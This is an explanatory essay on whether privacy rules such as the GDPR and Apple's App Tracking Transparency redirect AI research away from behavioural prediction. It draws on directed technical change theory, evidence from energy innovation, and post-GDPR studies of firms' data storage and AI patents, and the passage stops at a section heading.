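# Can restricting data access steer which AI capabilities get built?

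## Data rules, and what it means to steer research

A data restriction is a law, a platform's policy or a developer's own choice that makes some data unavailable or harder to use. Most restrictions on personal data exist to protect privacy. Some economists and policy writers hope that making personal data scarcer will also push AI research away from predicting and influencing people's behaviour and towards other abilities. They draw on the theory of directed technical change, which holds that profit steers research towards some technologies and away from others. Since 2018, Europe's data protection law, Apple's rules for iPhone apps and several smaller interventions have taken data away from companies and researchers that relied on it, so there is now some evidence on how they respond.

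Personal data matter here because of advertising. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from ads, and advertisers pay more when a platform can show ads to the people most likely to buy. Behavioural prediction (forecasting what a person will click, buy, choose or believe) therefore brings in revenue quickly, and that revenue funds a good deal of research on how to do it better. The forecasts rely on records of past behaviour. The argument is that if those records become scarce, the research will become less profitable and researchers will move to other work.

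The same records can have many uses, and a rule about records affects all of them at once. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, note that search engines use past clicks to rank results, that shops use past ratings to recommend products, and that search logs could help health researchers spot disease outbreaks.

### Where data enter an AI system

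To build a model that predicts whether someone will click on an ad for running shoes, developers start with a table of past events. Each row records what the company knew about one person (age, city, pages visited last week), which ad that person saw, and a label, which is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers set some rows aside to test the trained model.

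The company also needs data when it uses the system. To decide whether to show the ad to a particular woman in Lyon, it needs her record, since even a well-trained model gives a poor forecast for a person whose row is blank. Once she has seen the ad, the company can record whether she clicks or buys, which adds a new row for the next round of training. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, describe a similar pattern in AI development generally, in which developers need data for training, testing and deployment and repeat the cycle several times. A restriction can apply to the existing training data, the record of the person being assessed or the feedback, and a company may lose one of these and keep the rest.

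Behavioural records, such as click logs, differ from the general text that developers use to train large language models. The basic training task is to predict the next word of a passage, and the passage itself supplies the answer, so developers don't need to know who wrote it or what its readers did next. Much of that text is also on the open web, where any company can copy it. A click log, by contrast, is useful for targeting only while it links a series of actions to one person. The company that runs the service often holds the only copy, and the log becomes outdated as tastes change.

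Data protection law can apply to both. Web text contains many names and life stories, and King and Meinhardt point out that personal information in a training set is likely to bring a system under that law even if the system makes no decisions about individuals. Still, a rule that removes all the data from the click table may leave a chatbot's training text almost intact.

### What the GDPR requires

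The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so a click log that includes a device number usually counts. The law presumes that using personal data is illegal unless the company has a sound legal basis (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). It lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party.

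The legal bases that matter most for commercial AI are consent and legitimate interest. King and Meinhardt call consent the strictest, and people can withdraw it later. Hoofnagle and colleagues compare the high standard for consent to that for medical treatment, and think it rules out consent as a legal basis in many settings. Legitimate interest gives the most latitude because a company can cite its own business needs, though it must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned.

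Besides having a legal basis, a company must follow the principle of purpose limitation, which requires it to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A grocer that collects addresses to deliver food cannot simply feed them into a model that guesses household income. The principle ties each set of data to the reason the company gave for collecting it. Despite its name, it does not rank lawful purposes, so a company that names ad prediction as its purpose from the outset, and has a legal basis, may use the data to predict ad responses.

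Data minimisation works in a similar way. Data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's stated purpose. The principle limits how much data a company can use to pursue a goal, but it hardly restricts which goals the company can choose.

People also have the right to see the data an organization holds about them, correct it, move it to another company and, within limits, object to its use or demand its deletion. Article 22 protects them against decisions that are made by a machine alone and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines under the old law were trivial. In 2017 the French regulator imposed its maximum fine on Facebook for tracking users for advertising, which was 150,000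 euros according to Hoofnagle and colleagues.

Regulators have used the GDPR against chatbots too. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority concluded that OpenAI had unlawfully collected personal data, including users' conversations, to train ChatGPT, and told the company to block Italian users. King and Meinhardt recount that in April OpenAI published a notice about its training data and added an age check and an opt-out form, and the authority let the service resume while it continued to investigate. OpenAI changed the terms on which it gathered data but did not have to change what ChatGPT was for.

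The rules may soon loosen for AI developers. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says the text would expressly let developers rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to process personal data for building and running AI. Many developers already do this, though its legality is disputed. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027.

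### Apple's tracking prompt

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is a rule made by a private company, Apple. Since April 2021 it has required iPhone and iPad apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and sites. *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, an Apple talk for developers, illustrates what counts as tracking with an imaginary app for finding nearby places. If a user searches for waffles and the app later shows her an ad for breakfast, that is not tracking, because the app relied on first-party data, which is what a company records about people using its own service. It is also not tracking if the company adds her interest in tacos from a second app it owns.

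But suppose a food delivery company tells the first company that she orders late at night. The first company would need permission to match the two records by her email address in order to advertise an all-day breakfast restaurant. Her late orders are off-platform data, which is what a platform learns about its users from other companies' apps and sites.

The technical part of the rule concerns the advertising identifier, a device-specific number that any app on the device could once read by default. If a shoe shop's app and a social network's app both report the same number, an ad network can tell that one person uses both. If the owner refuses, the phone returns a string of zeros, as does every other phone whose owner refused, so the number identifies nobody. The login-software company Okta (2021) explains that, without a shared login, the two developers then cannot tell that they have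 a user in common.

Apple's policy also requires permission to match people by email address, even if the developer scrambles the address first. Developers may not withhold features from people who refuse. They also may not identify a phone from its settings, location or network connection, a practice known as fingerprinting, even if the user has agreed to tracking.

A refusal also cuts off feedback on whether an ad led to a sale. Suppose someone sees the running-shoe ad in a social app on Monday and buys the shoes in the shop's app on Wednesday. The view is recorded in one company's database and the sale in another's, and without the identifier, the ad network has no common key to match them and write a 1 in the label column. Apple treats such matching as tracking even when the advertiser receives only totals. As a substitute, it offers ad networks its own measurement tools, which it describes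 as privacy-preserving. ATT therefore removes many of the labels as well as some of the columns that describe the person, and developers cannot train a model to forecast purchases they have no record of.

How much data the rule removes depends on how many people refuse. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, cites reported agreement rates of 11 to 15% after the launch and an industry average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026. The prompt's wording may also affect how many people refuse, and it is changing in Europe. In August 2026 Germany's competition authority accepted binding commitments from Apple to drop the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol from the prompt, though a phone will still return zeros if its owner refuses. The authority's preliminary view was that the prompt steered people towards refusal, while the prompt for Apple's own personalised ads steered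 them towards consent. (Apple's ads do not need the ATT prompt, because they run on data from Apple's own apps.) Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reports that from version 27.2 of the iPhone's software the new prompt is the only one available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and that apps anywhere in the EU may ask again after a year.

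ATT most hurts companies that depend on data about other companies' customers. Hoofnagle and colleagues think the GDPR also favors firms that deal directly with the people whose data they hold over third-party ad firms. Under either rule, a platform with a billion users still has a great deal of its own data to learn from.

### Volume, method and purpose

When data become scarce, research can change in volume, method or purpose, and people who argue about data rules often conflate these changes. For example, a company might have 60 researchers predicting ad clicks and 40 working on translation when a new rule makes click records expensive. If it lays off 20 people and keeps the same proportions, with 48 on ads and 32 on translation, the volume of research falls but its direction stays the same.

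Data-intensive methods depend on large amounts of data to perform well, while data-saving methods get more out of each unit of data. If all 60 ad researchers stay but most switch from data-intensive to data-saving methods, the method of the research changes. Its purpose changes only if people move from ads to translation, which is what anyone who wants to steer AI away from influencing people hopes for. A system's persuasion capability, its measured ability to change what people believe or do, also belongs under purpose, regardless of how much data its developers needed.

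A data rule can change the method used to build a capability without changing the capability itself. For example, a country might forbid video services to keep viewing records for more than 30 days or to store them centrally. A service that had used five years of records to predict which subscribers were about to cancel, and which offer would keep them, could instead put a small model on each subscriber's phone. The model would use the last month's viewing and send back only a broad category, such as "mostly crime dramas". This example is hypothetical, but Biega and Finck describe systems that discard old records, and others that keep the details on the user's device and share only coarse topics.

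Suppose after two years the forecasts are as good as ever. The company has published papers on learning from little data, and its subscribers have more privacy. It still predicts who will cancel and persuades them to stay. It may even do this with more subscribers than before, since a method that needs only one month of viewing data also works on people who joined last month.

An outsider could easily mistake a change in the volume or method of research for a change in its purpose. Economists can track volume and method through evidence such as patents, papers and the amount of data a firm stores, but purpose is harder to observe. A patented method for learning from fewer examples could be useful to an ad network or a cancer clinic, and the company that files the patent may not yet know which.

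### Measuring the effect of a rule

Economists who study these rules often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose European firms subject to a rule filed 50 AI patents in the year before it and 55 in the year after, while similar American firms not subject to it filed 40 and then 52. European filings rose by 5 and American filings by 12, so the estimated effect of the rule is 5 − 12 = −7, or 7 fewer European filings.

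The calculation assumes that without the rule both groups would have gained the same number. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The calculation also assumes that the rule did not affect the comparison group, which may not hold for data rules. The GDPR, for example, applies to American firms that offer services to people in the EU. And if ATT leads advertisers to move money from iPhone apps to Android apps, comparing the two counts that money twice, as a loss to iPhone apps and a gain to Android apps.

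## What economic theory predicts when data become scarce

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If farm wages rise while steel stays cheap, for example, a manufacturer has reason to design a harvester that needs one driver instead of three. Economists call this induced innovation. It suggests that if a rule makes personal records more expensive, research will shift toward methods that need fewer of them.

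The incentive to invent ways of using less of an input depends on its share of a firm's costs, not just its price. A method that lets a firm use a tenth less data cuts total costs by 5% if data make up half of them, but by only 0.2% if data make up 2%, however expensive each record is. According to *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), the economist Charles Kennedy linked the direction of invention to these cost shares in 1964. The standard modern model, from Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), accounts for both the price of an input and the amount of it in use.

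### The price effect and the market size effect

Acemoglu's model has two inputs, and inventors can improve the technology used with either one. For AI, the inputs could be data and computing power (compute). A data-augmenting method achieves with 80 records what used to take 100, and a compute-augmenting method reduces the hours of chip time needed in the same way.

When data become scarce, each remaining record becomes more valuable, so firms will pay more for a method that gets extra use out of it. This price effect draws research towards the scarce input. But there are also fewer records to use the method on, so its inventor makes fewer sales. This market size effect draws research towards the abundant input, which here is compute.

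Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a developer loses half of its click records. If it can make up for most of the loss by training a bigger model for longer on the remaining records, data and compute are substitutes and σ is above 1. If the extra compute helps little because the model has already learned what it can from those records, data and compute are complements and σ is below 1.

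If data and compute are complements, a shortage of data raises the value of each record by a larger proportion than it cuts the number of records. Data then take up more of the budget, and the price effect outweighs the market size effect. If they are substitutes, firms turn to compute, the value of a record rises only a little, and the market size effect is larger.

The algebra takes two steps. Write D and C for the amounts of data and compute, and A_D and A_C for how much a firm gets out of each unit. The profit from improving data technology, relative to compute technology, is proportional to

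(A_D / A_C)^(−1/σ) × (D / C)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The second factor combines the price and market size effects. The first means that the further data methods have already come, compared with compute methods, the less another advance on them will earn. Inventors keep moving to the better-paid side until both pay equally. If the costs of research stay the same, that happens when

A_D / A_C = constant × (D / C)^(σ − 1)

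When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a fall in D/C raises A_D/A_C. Scarcer data then lead to more research into data-saving methods, as Hicks would have expected. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and scarcer data lead to less of this research.

### An example with data and compute

Suppose σ is 0.4 and the ratio of data to compute falls by 12%, both close to estimates for European firms after the GDPR. Then 0.88^(0.4 − 1) is about 1.08, so the balance of research shifts about 8% towards data-saving methods. The table shows the same 12% fall for two other values of σ. The middle columns give the effects before any new technology arrives.

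| σ | Value of a unit of data, relative to compute | Spending on data, relative to compute | Long-run balance of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | up 38% | up 21% | 8% towards data-saving |
| 1 | up 14% | no change | no change |
| 2 | up 7% | down 6% | 12% away from data-saving |

The 8% is an illustration, not an estimate of any law's effect. Acemoglu's formula takes the amounts of the two inputs as given, which makes sense for something like the number of graduates in a country. But firms choose how many records to store and how much computing to rent, partly in response to the technology they already have. Some of a 12% fall could therefore be a result of better data-saving methods rather than their cause.

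The σ in the formula also describes the whole economy. When data become expensive, a single firm can only rearrange its own inputs, but customers can also switch from firms that use a lot of data to firms that use little. The economy-wide σ is therefore likely to be higher than a single firm's. If σ were 0.8, the same fall in data would tilt research by less than 3%, and if it were above 1, the tilt would reverse.

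Estimates of σ can also change drastically with the method. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' labour at four AI firms, and does not cover data. One specification gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute replaces researchers easily. Another, which measures compute in frontier-scale experiments, gives a figure indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more of either input is little use without more of the other. There may also be no single σ. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a separate elasticity for each pair of inputs to computer-vision models, and each one varies with the amounts a developer already uses.

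Even a reliable σ would only predict the balance of research, not its volume.

### When a cost moves research to another purpose

The formula does not distinguish between purposes, since firms that predict ad clicks and firms that read X-rays could all adopt data-saving methods. The climate policy model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) is a better guide to the choice between purposes.

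Their economy uses a clean input and a dirty one, which we can think of as electricity from wind and from coal. Each period, every scientist chooses to work on either wind or coal machines. She is randomly assigned one machine and has a certain probability of improving it by a fixed percentage. If she succeeds, she gets a patent for one period. Her expected profit depends on the price of the electricity, the size of the market for the machines and how good the machines already are. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out that, apart from differences in the chance of success, this means scientists go to the sector with the larger revenue.

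In the case of AI, behavioural prediction takes the place of coal, and some other application, such as translation, takes the place of wind. A rule that makes personal data costly works like a tax on behavioural prediction. Its effect on revenue depends on how easily customers can replace one product with the other. This product elasticity is separate from σ, which describes the inputs.

Suppose ad forecasts become 0.62% more expensive to supply, which is in the range of estimates for the GDPR, and suppliers pass the whole increase on to customers. (The increase can be this small even if data become much more expensive, because if data make up 3% of costs and their price rises by a fifth, total costs rise by 0.6%.) If the product elasticity is 3, sales of forecasts fall by about 1.8% relative to the other application. Relative revenue falls by only about 1.2% (1.0062^(1 − 3) ≈ 0.988), because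 customers pay 0.62% more for each forecast they still buy.

If the product elasticity were 1, the higher price would offset the lost sales, and scientists would have no reason to move to other applications. At 0.5, the cost increase would raise the relative revenue of ad forecasting by 0.3% and draw research into it. A cost imposed on one application therefore moves research elsewhere only if customers see the alternatives as good substitutes.

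Clean energy can often replace dirty energy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite elasticities of substitution of 2 to 3 between the two, and above 3 in electricity generation, which is plausible because appliances run equally well on electricity from either source. The substitute for an ad forecast is much less obvious. A shoe shop cannot use a model that discovers antibiotics or translates Portuguese to find people who want shoes. If forecasts become expensive, the shop will probably look for another way to sell shoes. It might place ads on pages about marathons, which requires no record of the reader, or pay a platform that has detailed data on its own users. Both are good substitutes for the shop, but the platform's service is still behavioural prediction, and the ads on marathon pages still aim to influence what people buy.

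### Head starts and temporary policies

The 1.2% loss of revenue also has to be large enough to make scientists switch research areas. If research on ad forecasting pays 1.5 times as much as research on the alternative, the loss lowers that ratio to 1.48, and no scientist switches. With a product elasticity of 3, costs would have to rise by about 22% to make the two equally attractive.

In the clean/dirty model, such gaps tend to widen by themselves if the two products are substitutes. Each improvement builds on the last, so a 10% advance on a good machine adds more than a 10% advance on a poor one. The better technology also attracts more workers, which creates a bigger market for the next improvement. Scientists therefore choose the leading sector, which increases its lead. Economists call this path dependence, and in the model it keeps research in coal indefinitely unless the government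 intervenes.

It also means that an intervention can be temporary. Suppose coal machines have a productivity of 100 and wind machines 50, and research improves the chosen kind by 10% per period. If a subsidy moves all scientists to wind, wind overtakes coal after eight periods, and from about then on scientists will choose it without a subsidy. If the government waits five periods, coal will have reached 161 and the subsidy must last 13 periods. The economy grows more slowly while scientists improve the weaker technology, so delay prolongs the slow growth.

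Whether a temporary policy is enough also depends on the elasticity. If machines account for a third of production costs, the threshold in the model is 1.5. Above it, coal use stops growing once research has moved to wind. Between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still redirects research permanently, but coal output keeps growing because progress in wind makes the whole economy richer and raises demand for coal. Below 1, where the economy needs both inputs, scientists gradually return to their earlier split between wind and coal research when the subsidy ends. Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would distort the rest of the economy more than necessary.

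Behavioural prediction has this kind of head start because of its advertising revenue. But AI may be less path-dependent than energy. In the model, improving coal plants does nothing to improve wind turbines, whereas a better way to train neural networks may help with both targeting ads and reading X-rays. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that if such spillovers are strong enough, research can settle into a steady division between sectors. It would then be easier to attract researchers to a new purpose, but the effects of a temporary push would be more likely to wear off.

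### The evidence from energy

Economists have tested these predictions most thoroughly on energy, where prices have varied widely and patents record what inventors worked on. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions, and that the quality of existing knowledge also mattered.

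In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) sorted patents into 22 technologies, half of them ways to supply energy, such as solar power, and half ways to use less, such as recovering waste heat from factories. He measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans, to cancel out changes in patenting that affected every field equally. Applications for most of the technologies jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s.

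The surge was short, with patenting in most of the groups peaking in the late 1970s even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors cited the newer patents less often than the older ones, which suggests that each new patent gave them less to build on. Some of the first wave may not have been new research at all, since engineers could use existing ideas that had previously been too expensive. In *Lessons From Patents*, a review of his own work, Popp (2003) expects higher energy prices to increase research on conservation immediately but not necessarily for long. If data-saving research follows the same pattern, a burst of patents just after a privacy law would be weak evidence of a lasting change.

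The closest test of the clean/dirty model comes from cars. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) compared patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with patents on combustion engines across 80 countries. Car makers that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, patented more of the clean technologies and fewer of the dirty ones. The study also found path dependence, with firms tending to continue with the kind of technology that they and others around them had worked on before. In this case, research moved from one product to another, and drivers could follow because an electric car does the same job as a petrol car.

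Innovation can change direction without changing its overall rate. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied air conditioners and water heaters and found that the overall rate of innovation seemed to be independent of energy prices, but the kind of innovation changed. Air conditioners became cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after the oil price shocks.

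The most instructive case for data policy is fuel use across the American economy. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* that capital and labour can hardly replace energy in the short run, and that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when the oil shocks hit. Their follow-up paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), uses an elasticity of substitution of just 0.02. It shows energy-saving technology almost flat from 1949 to 1973 and rising fast afterwards, as the theory predicts for strong complements.

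However, nobody can observe energy-saving technology directly, so Hassler and colleagues infer it from output, fuel use and energy's share of income. With an elasticity that low, their measure is close to output per unit of fuel, which can also rise when an economy moves from steel to software. The timing fits the theory well, but with only one oil crisis and no controlled comparison, other explanations remain possible.

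In their data, fuel use per worker fell after 1973, but fuel use multiplied by its efficiency kept pace with output. Americans went on heating, driving and manufacturing, using less fuel for each task. This is a gain for the climate, because the harm comes from the fuel. The equivalent in AI would disappoint someone who wants less AI that influences people, because companies would make as many predictions as before with fewer records.

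### How data differ from fuel

Unlike oil, data are what economists call non-rival, because a thousand developers can train models on the same click log at once without using it up. Data therefore become scarce when someone blocks access or people stop producing them. A privacy rule can also make data unavailable at any price, in which case inventors can respond only to the value of the records they cannot get, rather than to a price.

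An oil shock raises the price of fuel for every factory, but a data rule may affect one firm and not another. If a small ad network loses records that a large platform keeps, the economy still has the same data, but the network now has a strong reason to invent data-saving methods and the platform has none. The formula has a single D for the whole economy, so it gives the same result as if nothing had changed.

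Data about one person reveal something about others. Someone who gives an app her contacts, her genome or her shopping history helps the company make guesses about her friends, her brother or people with similar habits. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes personal data too cheap.

Two sisters, Anna and Bea, have similar tastes. Anna hardly minds being tracked and will sell her data for 1 euro. Bea would pay 10 euros to keep hers private, but Anna's data reveal 80% of what a platform wants to know about Bea. Bea therefore has only 2 euros' worth of privacy left to protect, and she sells for 2. If the two records are worth 6 euros to the platform, it pays 3 and makes a profit of 3, while the sisters lose privacy they valued at 11. The numbers are invented, but the paper describes the same mechanism. It also finds that competition between platforms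 does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off without a market for their data.

### Does the market overinvest in predicting behaviour?

Cheap data encourage companies to collect too much, but whether that is harmful depends on how they use the data. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), by the same economists, takes up that question. In its model, a platform recommends products to a user who learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better at first than they are. A game might be free and delightful for a month, then impossible to enjoy without paying. The platform can learn which products are glossy from data on many earlier users, while the user cannot.

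If a bad product's superficial appeal fades quickly, better prediction helps the user, because the platform earns more by recommending products she will continue to like. If the appeal lasts, the platform profits by steering her towards bad products whose flaws she will take a long time to notice. A larger choice of products can make this worse, since it gives the platform more superficially appealing ones to offer.

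Neither paper models a choice between research projects. The argument that markets overinvest in behavioural prediction comes from combining the papers with the theory of directed technical change, in which researchers choose projects according to revenue. A purchase the buyer later regrets still counts as full revenue. The company also pays less for people's data than their lost privacy is worth to them. For both reasons, research on predicting behaviour can be worth more to the company than to society, and too many researchers will choose it. On this view, a rule that made personal data more expensive would correct a price that is too low.

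The case against restricting behavioural data is serious. Much behavioural prediction matches people with things they want. A maker of left-handed scissors can't afford to advertise to everyone, and most people don't want to see its ads, so predicting which tenth of the population is left-handed helps both the company and the public. Ads also pay for search engines, maps and video that people use for free. If targeting gets worse, companies may show more ads, charge fees or offer a poorer service, and fees are hardest on people with the least money.

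Because data about one person reveal information about others, one patient's records can also improve another's treatment. Nobody pays Anna for that benefit either, so people may share too little data for such purposes. Restricting the data themselves would reduce both the manipulation and the medical benefits.

I doubt theory alone can settle the matter. Even in the manipulation model, better prediction can help or harm users, depending on how long a product's gloss lasts, which will differ between a pair of shoes and a loan. The two papers show how overinvestment could arise, but they do not measure it.

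### What it would take to change the purpose

Suppose a government restricts personal data to move researchers out of behavioural prediction. The restriction raises the cost of forecasts, which pushes research towards other products. If σ is below 1, it also encourages research into data-saving methods. If those methods succeed, the cost of forecasts falls again and the incentive to switch weakens, so researchers can stay in behavioural prediction by using less data. The government's best hope is that data-saving research soon runs into diminishing returns, as energy research seems to have done, so that forecasts stay expensive.

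The restriction must also hurt behavioural prediction more than it hurts the alternatives. If costs rise by 5% for both ad forecasting and health research that relies on the same kind of records, their relative cost stays the same, and so does the reason to prefer one to the other. Language models trained mostly on public text would be much less affected. The rule must also constrain the companies that do most of the predicting. If it only stops firms from obtaining each other's data, a large platform may be left with cheaper forecasts than its rivals, more customers and more reason to hire researchers to improve its forecasts.

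Even then, research spending has to move to other work. Customers who give up forecasts need a good substitute from a different kind of research, or the rule will only replace one way of influencing people with another. A cost increase of half a percent will not move researchers, however long it lasts, if ad forecasting is far more profitable than anything else they could do. If another use of their skills already pays almost as well, a small increase could be enough, and path dependence would then help the government.

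## European firms' data use and AI patents after the GDPR

If the GDPR made data more expensive to keep, European firms should store less of it than similar firms elsewhere. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, checked this with the records of one of the largest cloud providers, a company that rents out storage and computing power over the internet. They revised the paper in February 2026. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored in each month from 2015 to 2021, and how many core-hours of computing it used. (Eight processor cores running for five hours make 40 core-hours.)

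The sample contains 37,304 firms, a little under half of them European. A quarter are software firms, and the rest include manufacturers, shops, banks and other service businesses. The study therefore shows how ordinary companies adjusted, only a few of which are likely to develop AI.

Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much before the GDPR. The two groups followed similar trends until the GDPR took effect in mid-2018. Two years later, the European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing relative to the American firms, or about 12% less data per core-hour. Cloud use was growing fast, so European firms may still have stored more data than they did in 2018.

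The results were similar for firms that used a single cloud provider and for start-ups, which tend to have no servers of their own. This suggests that firms did cut their data, rather than just move them to another provider or to their own servers. The results also held without the firms that used the provider's web services, so cookie banners alone do not explain them. The main estimates stop in March 2020 to exclude the effects of the pandemic.

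The provider's records do not include the contents of the files. One firm may have deleted five years of click logs, and another duplicate scans of old invoices. A company that has to justify what it keeps will presumably delete the least useful files first, so a 26% cut in storage probably reduced what firms could predict about their customers by less than 26%.

The study also excludes multinationals, defined as firms that used data centres in both Europe and the United States before the GDPR. Only part of such a firm's data falls under the law, and the firm can respond by moving data or operations across the Atlantic, which a domestic firm cannot do. Excluding multinationals makes the comparison cleaner, but Demirer and colleagues warn that it could understate the law's overall effect. The exclusion also means the results provide little evidence about Google or Meta, whose research matters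 most for behavioural prediction.

### How much more expensive data became

The GDPR's costs to firms include tighter security, staff time spent on deletion requests and the risk of a fine. Because these costs do not appear in the price of cloud storage, Demirer and colleagues inferred them from how firms behaved.

They first estimated the elasticity of substitution between data and computing, σ, from how firms responded to changes in cloud prices. It ranged from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software, so the two inputs are strong complements. They then took the part of each firm's change in its mix of data and computing after the GDPR that cloud prices could not explain, and calculated the hidden rise in the cost of data that would have caused it.

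Suppose a firm with a σ of 0.4 cuts its data per core-hour by 8% while cloud prices stay the same. The firm can't easily substitute computing for data, so only a large increase in the cost of data would make it cut that much. The ratio of data to computing varies with their relative cost raised to the power −σ, so the cost of data must have risen by a factor of 0.92^(−1/0.4), or about 23%. If σ were 2, the same cut would imply an increase of only 4%.

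The estimated increase averaged 22%. It was 28% for software firms, 20% for services and 15% for manufacturers. It was smaller for large firms and heavy users of computing. According to MIT Sloan, in an earlier draft of the paper, the law's estimated effect on the smallest firms was like that of a 25% tax on data.

These figures are less certain than the fall in storage. For the average 12% drop in data per core-hour, the simple formula gives a cost increase of 38%, well above the 22% that Demirer and colleagues estimated firm by firm. Anything else that changed European firms' mix of data and computing at that time could also be counted in the estimate as a cost of the law.

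A 22% increase in the cost of data has little effect on a firm's total costs. Data make up 23% of what the firms spend on data and computing, and the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Since most firms spend far more on staff, buildings and materials, total variable costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase totals 18.1 billion euros a year. This figure excludes fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, and any benefit to the people whose data firms no longer hold.

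Software firms therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each record, since they had very little reason to leave their line of business. With σ below 1, the theory of directed technical change predicts more research on data-saving methods.

### From stored data to research

Storing less data might also lead firms to do less research of every kind. *Uncertainty and Investments in Data and RD* (2025), a study of Italian firms from 2002 to 2024, found that more data leads firms to invest more in research and development, and that this research raises productivity only in firms that use a lot of data. To separate cause from effect, the study used changes in firms' data that came from the GDPR rather than from the firms' own choices.

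This method works only if the law affected research solely through data. Frey and Presidente (2024) give a reason to doubt that in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*. They found that the GDPR accelerated patenting in technologies related to the law itself, as companies developed ways to comply. For example, a firm might design a better system for encrypting customer records because of the law, regardless of how much data it holds.

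Frey and Presidente studied 276,638 patenting firms outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. They compared firms by their exposure to EU consumers, whose data the law protects. They measured exposure as the share of sales that each industry in each country made to EU consumers in 2010. For example, if the share was 30% for software firms in one country and 2% in another, the law should have affected the first group more.

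The profits of exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% after 2018, while their sales did not change, which suggests that the law raised their costs without driving away customers. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect on profits faded after about a year. Frey and Presidente do not firmly attribute it to the GDPR, because exposure to Europe could be linked to other changes at the same time.

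### A shift towards data-saving patents

The most direct evidence on the direction of AI research comes from Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*. They classified AI technologies by how much data each needs and applied the classification to patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They compared applicants more exposed to EU markets with those less exposed, before and after the GDPR.

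After the GDPR, the exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the change. The GDPR also appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU and strengthened the position of established companies. This is evidence that the volume of AI patents fell and their methods changed, but not that their purpose changed.

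The shift from data-intensive to data-saving AI patents was small. The blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the paper as finding a shift of about 1% for exposed applicants overall. For applicants based in the EU, it quotes a rise of 1.6 percentage points in data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 points in data-intensive ones. If these are shares of a firm's AI patents, a firm with 100 applications would have moved one or two of them from data-intensive to data-saving methods.

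The same post wrongly reports that AI research in general was moving towards methods that need less data. Frey and colleagues found a substantial shift towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s. The GDPR therefore seems to have pushed European firms against the trend, which makes the law a more plausible cause of their shift than if they had been moving in the same direction as the rest of the field, only faster. It also means that their shift of one or two points did little to offset the worldwide move towards data-intensive methods.

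The direction of the shift fits the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated. But lawyers write patent applications partly to win approval and impress investors. After 2018 they had good reason to emphasise how little personal data an invention needed, which could make research look more data-saving than it was.

Established companies probably gained because the law raised their costs less. Large firms can spread the cost of a legal department over more products, and Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for them than for small firms. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), a column on the same patent study, describes the law as consolidating the dominance of established firms. Incumbents with plenty of first-party data need data-saving methods less, so their larger share could weaken the shift toward those methods over time.

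### Studies with other results

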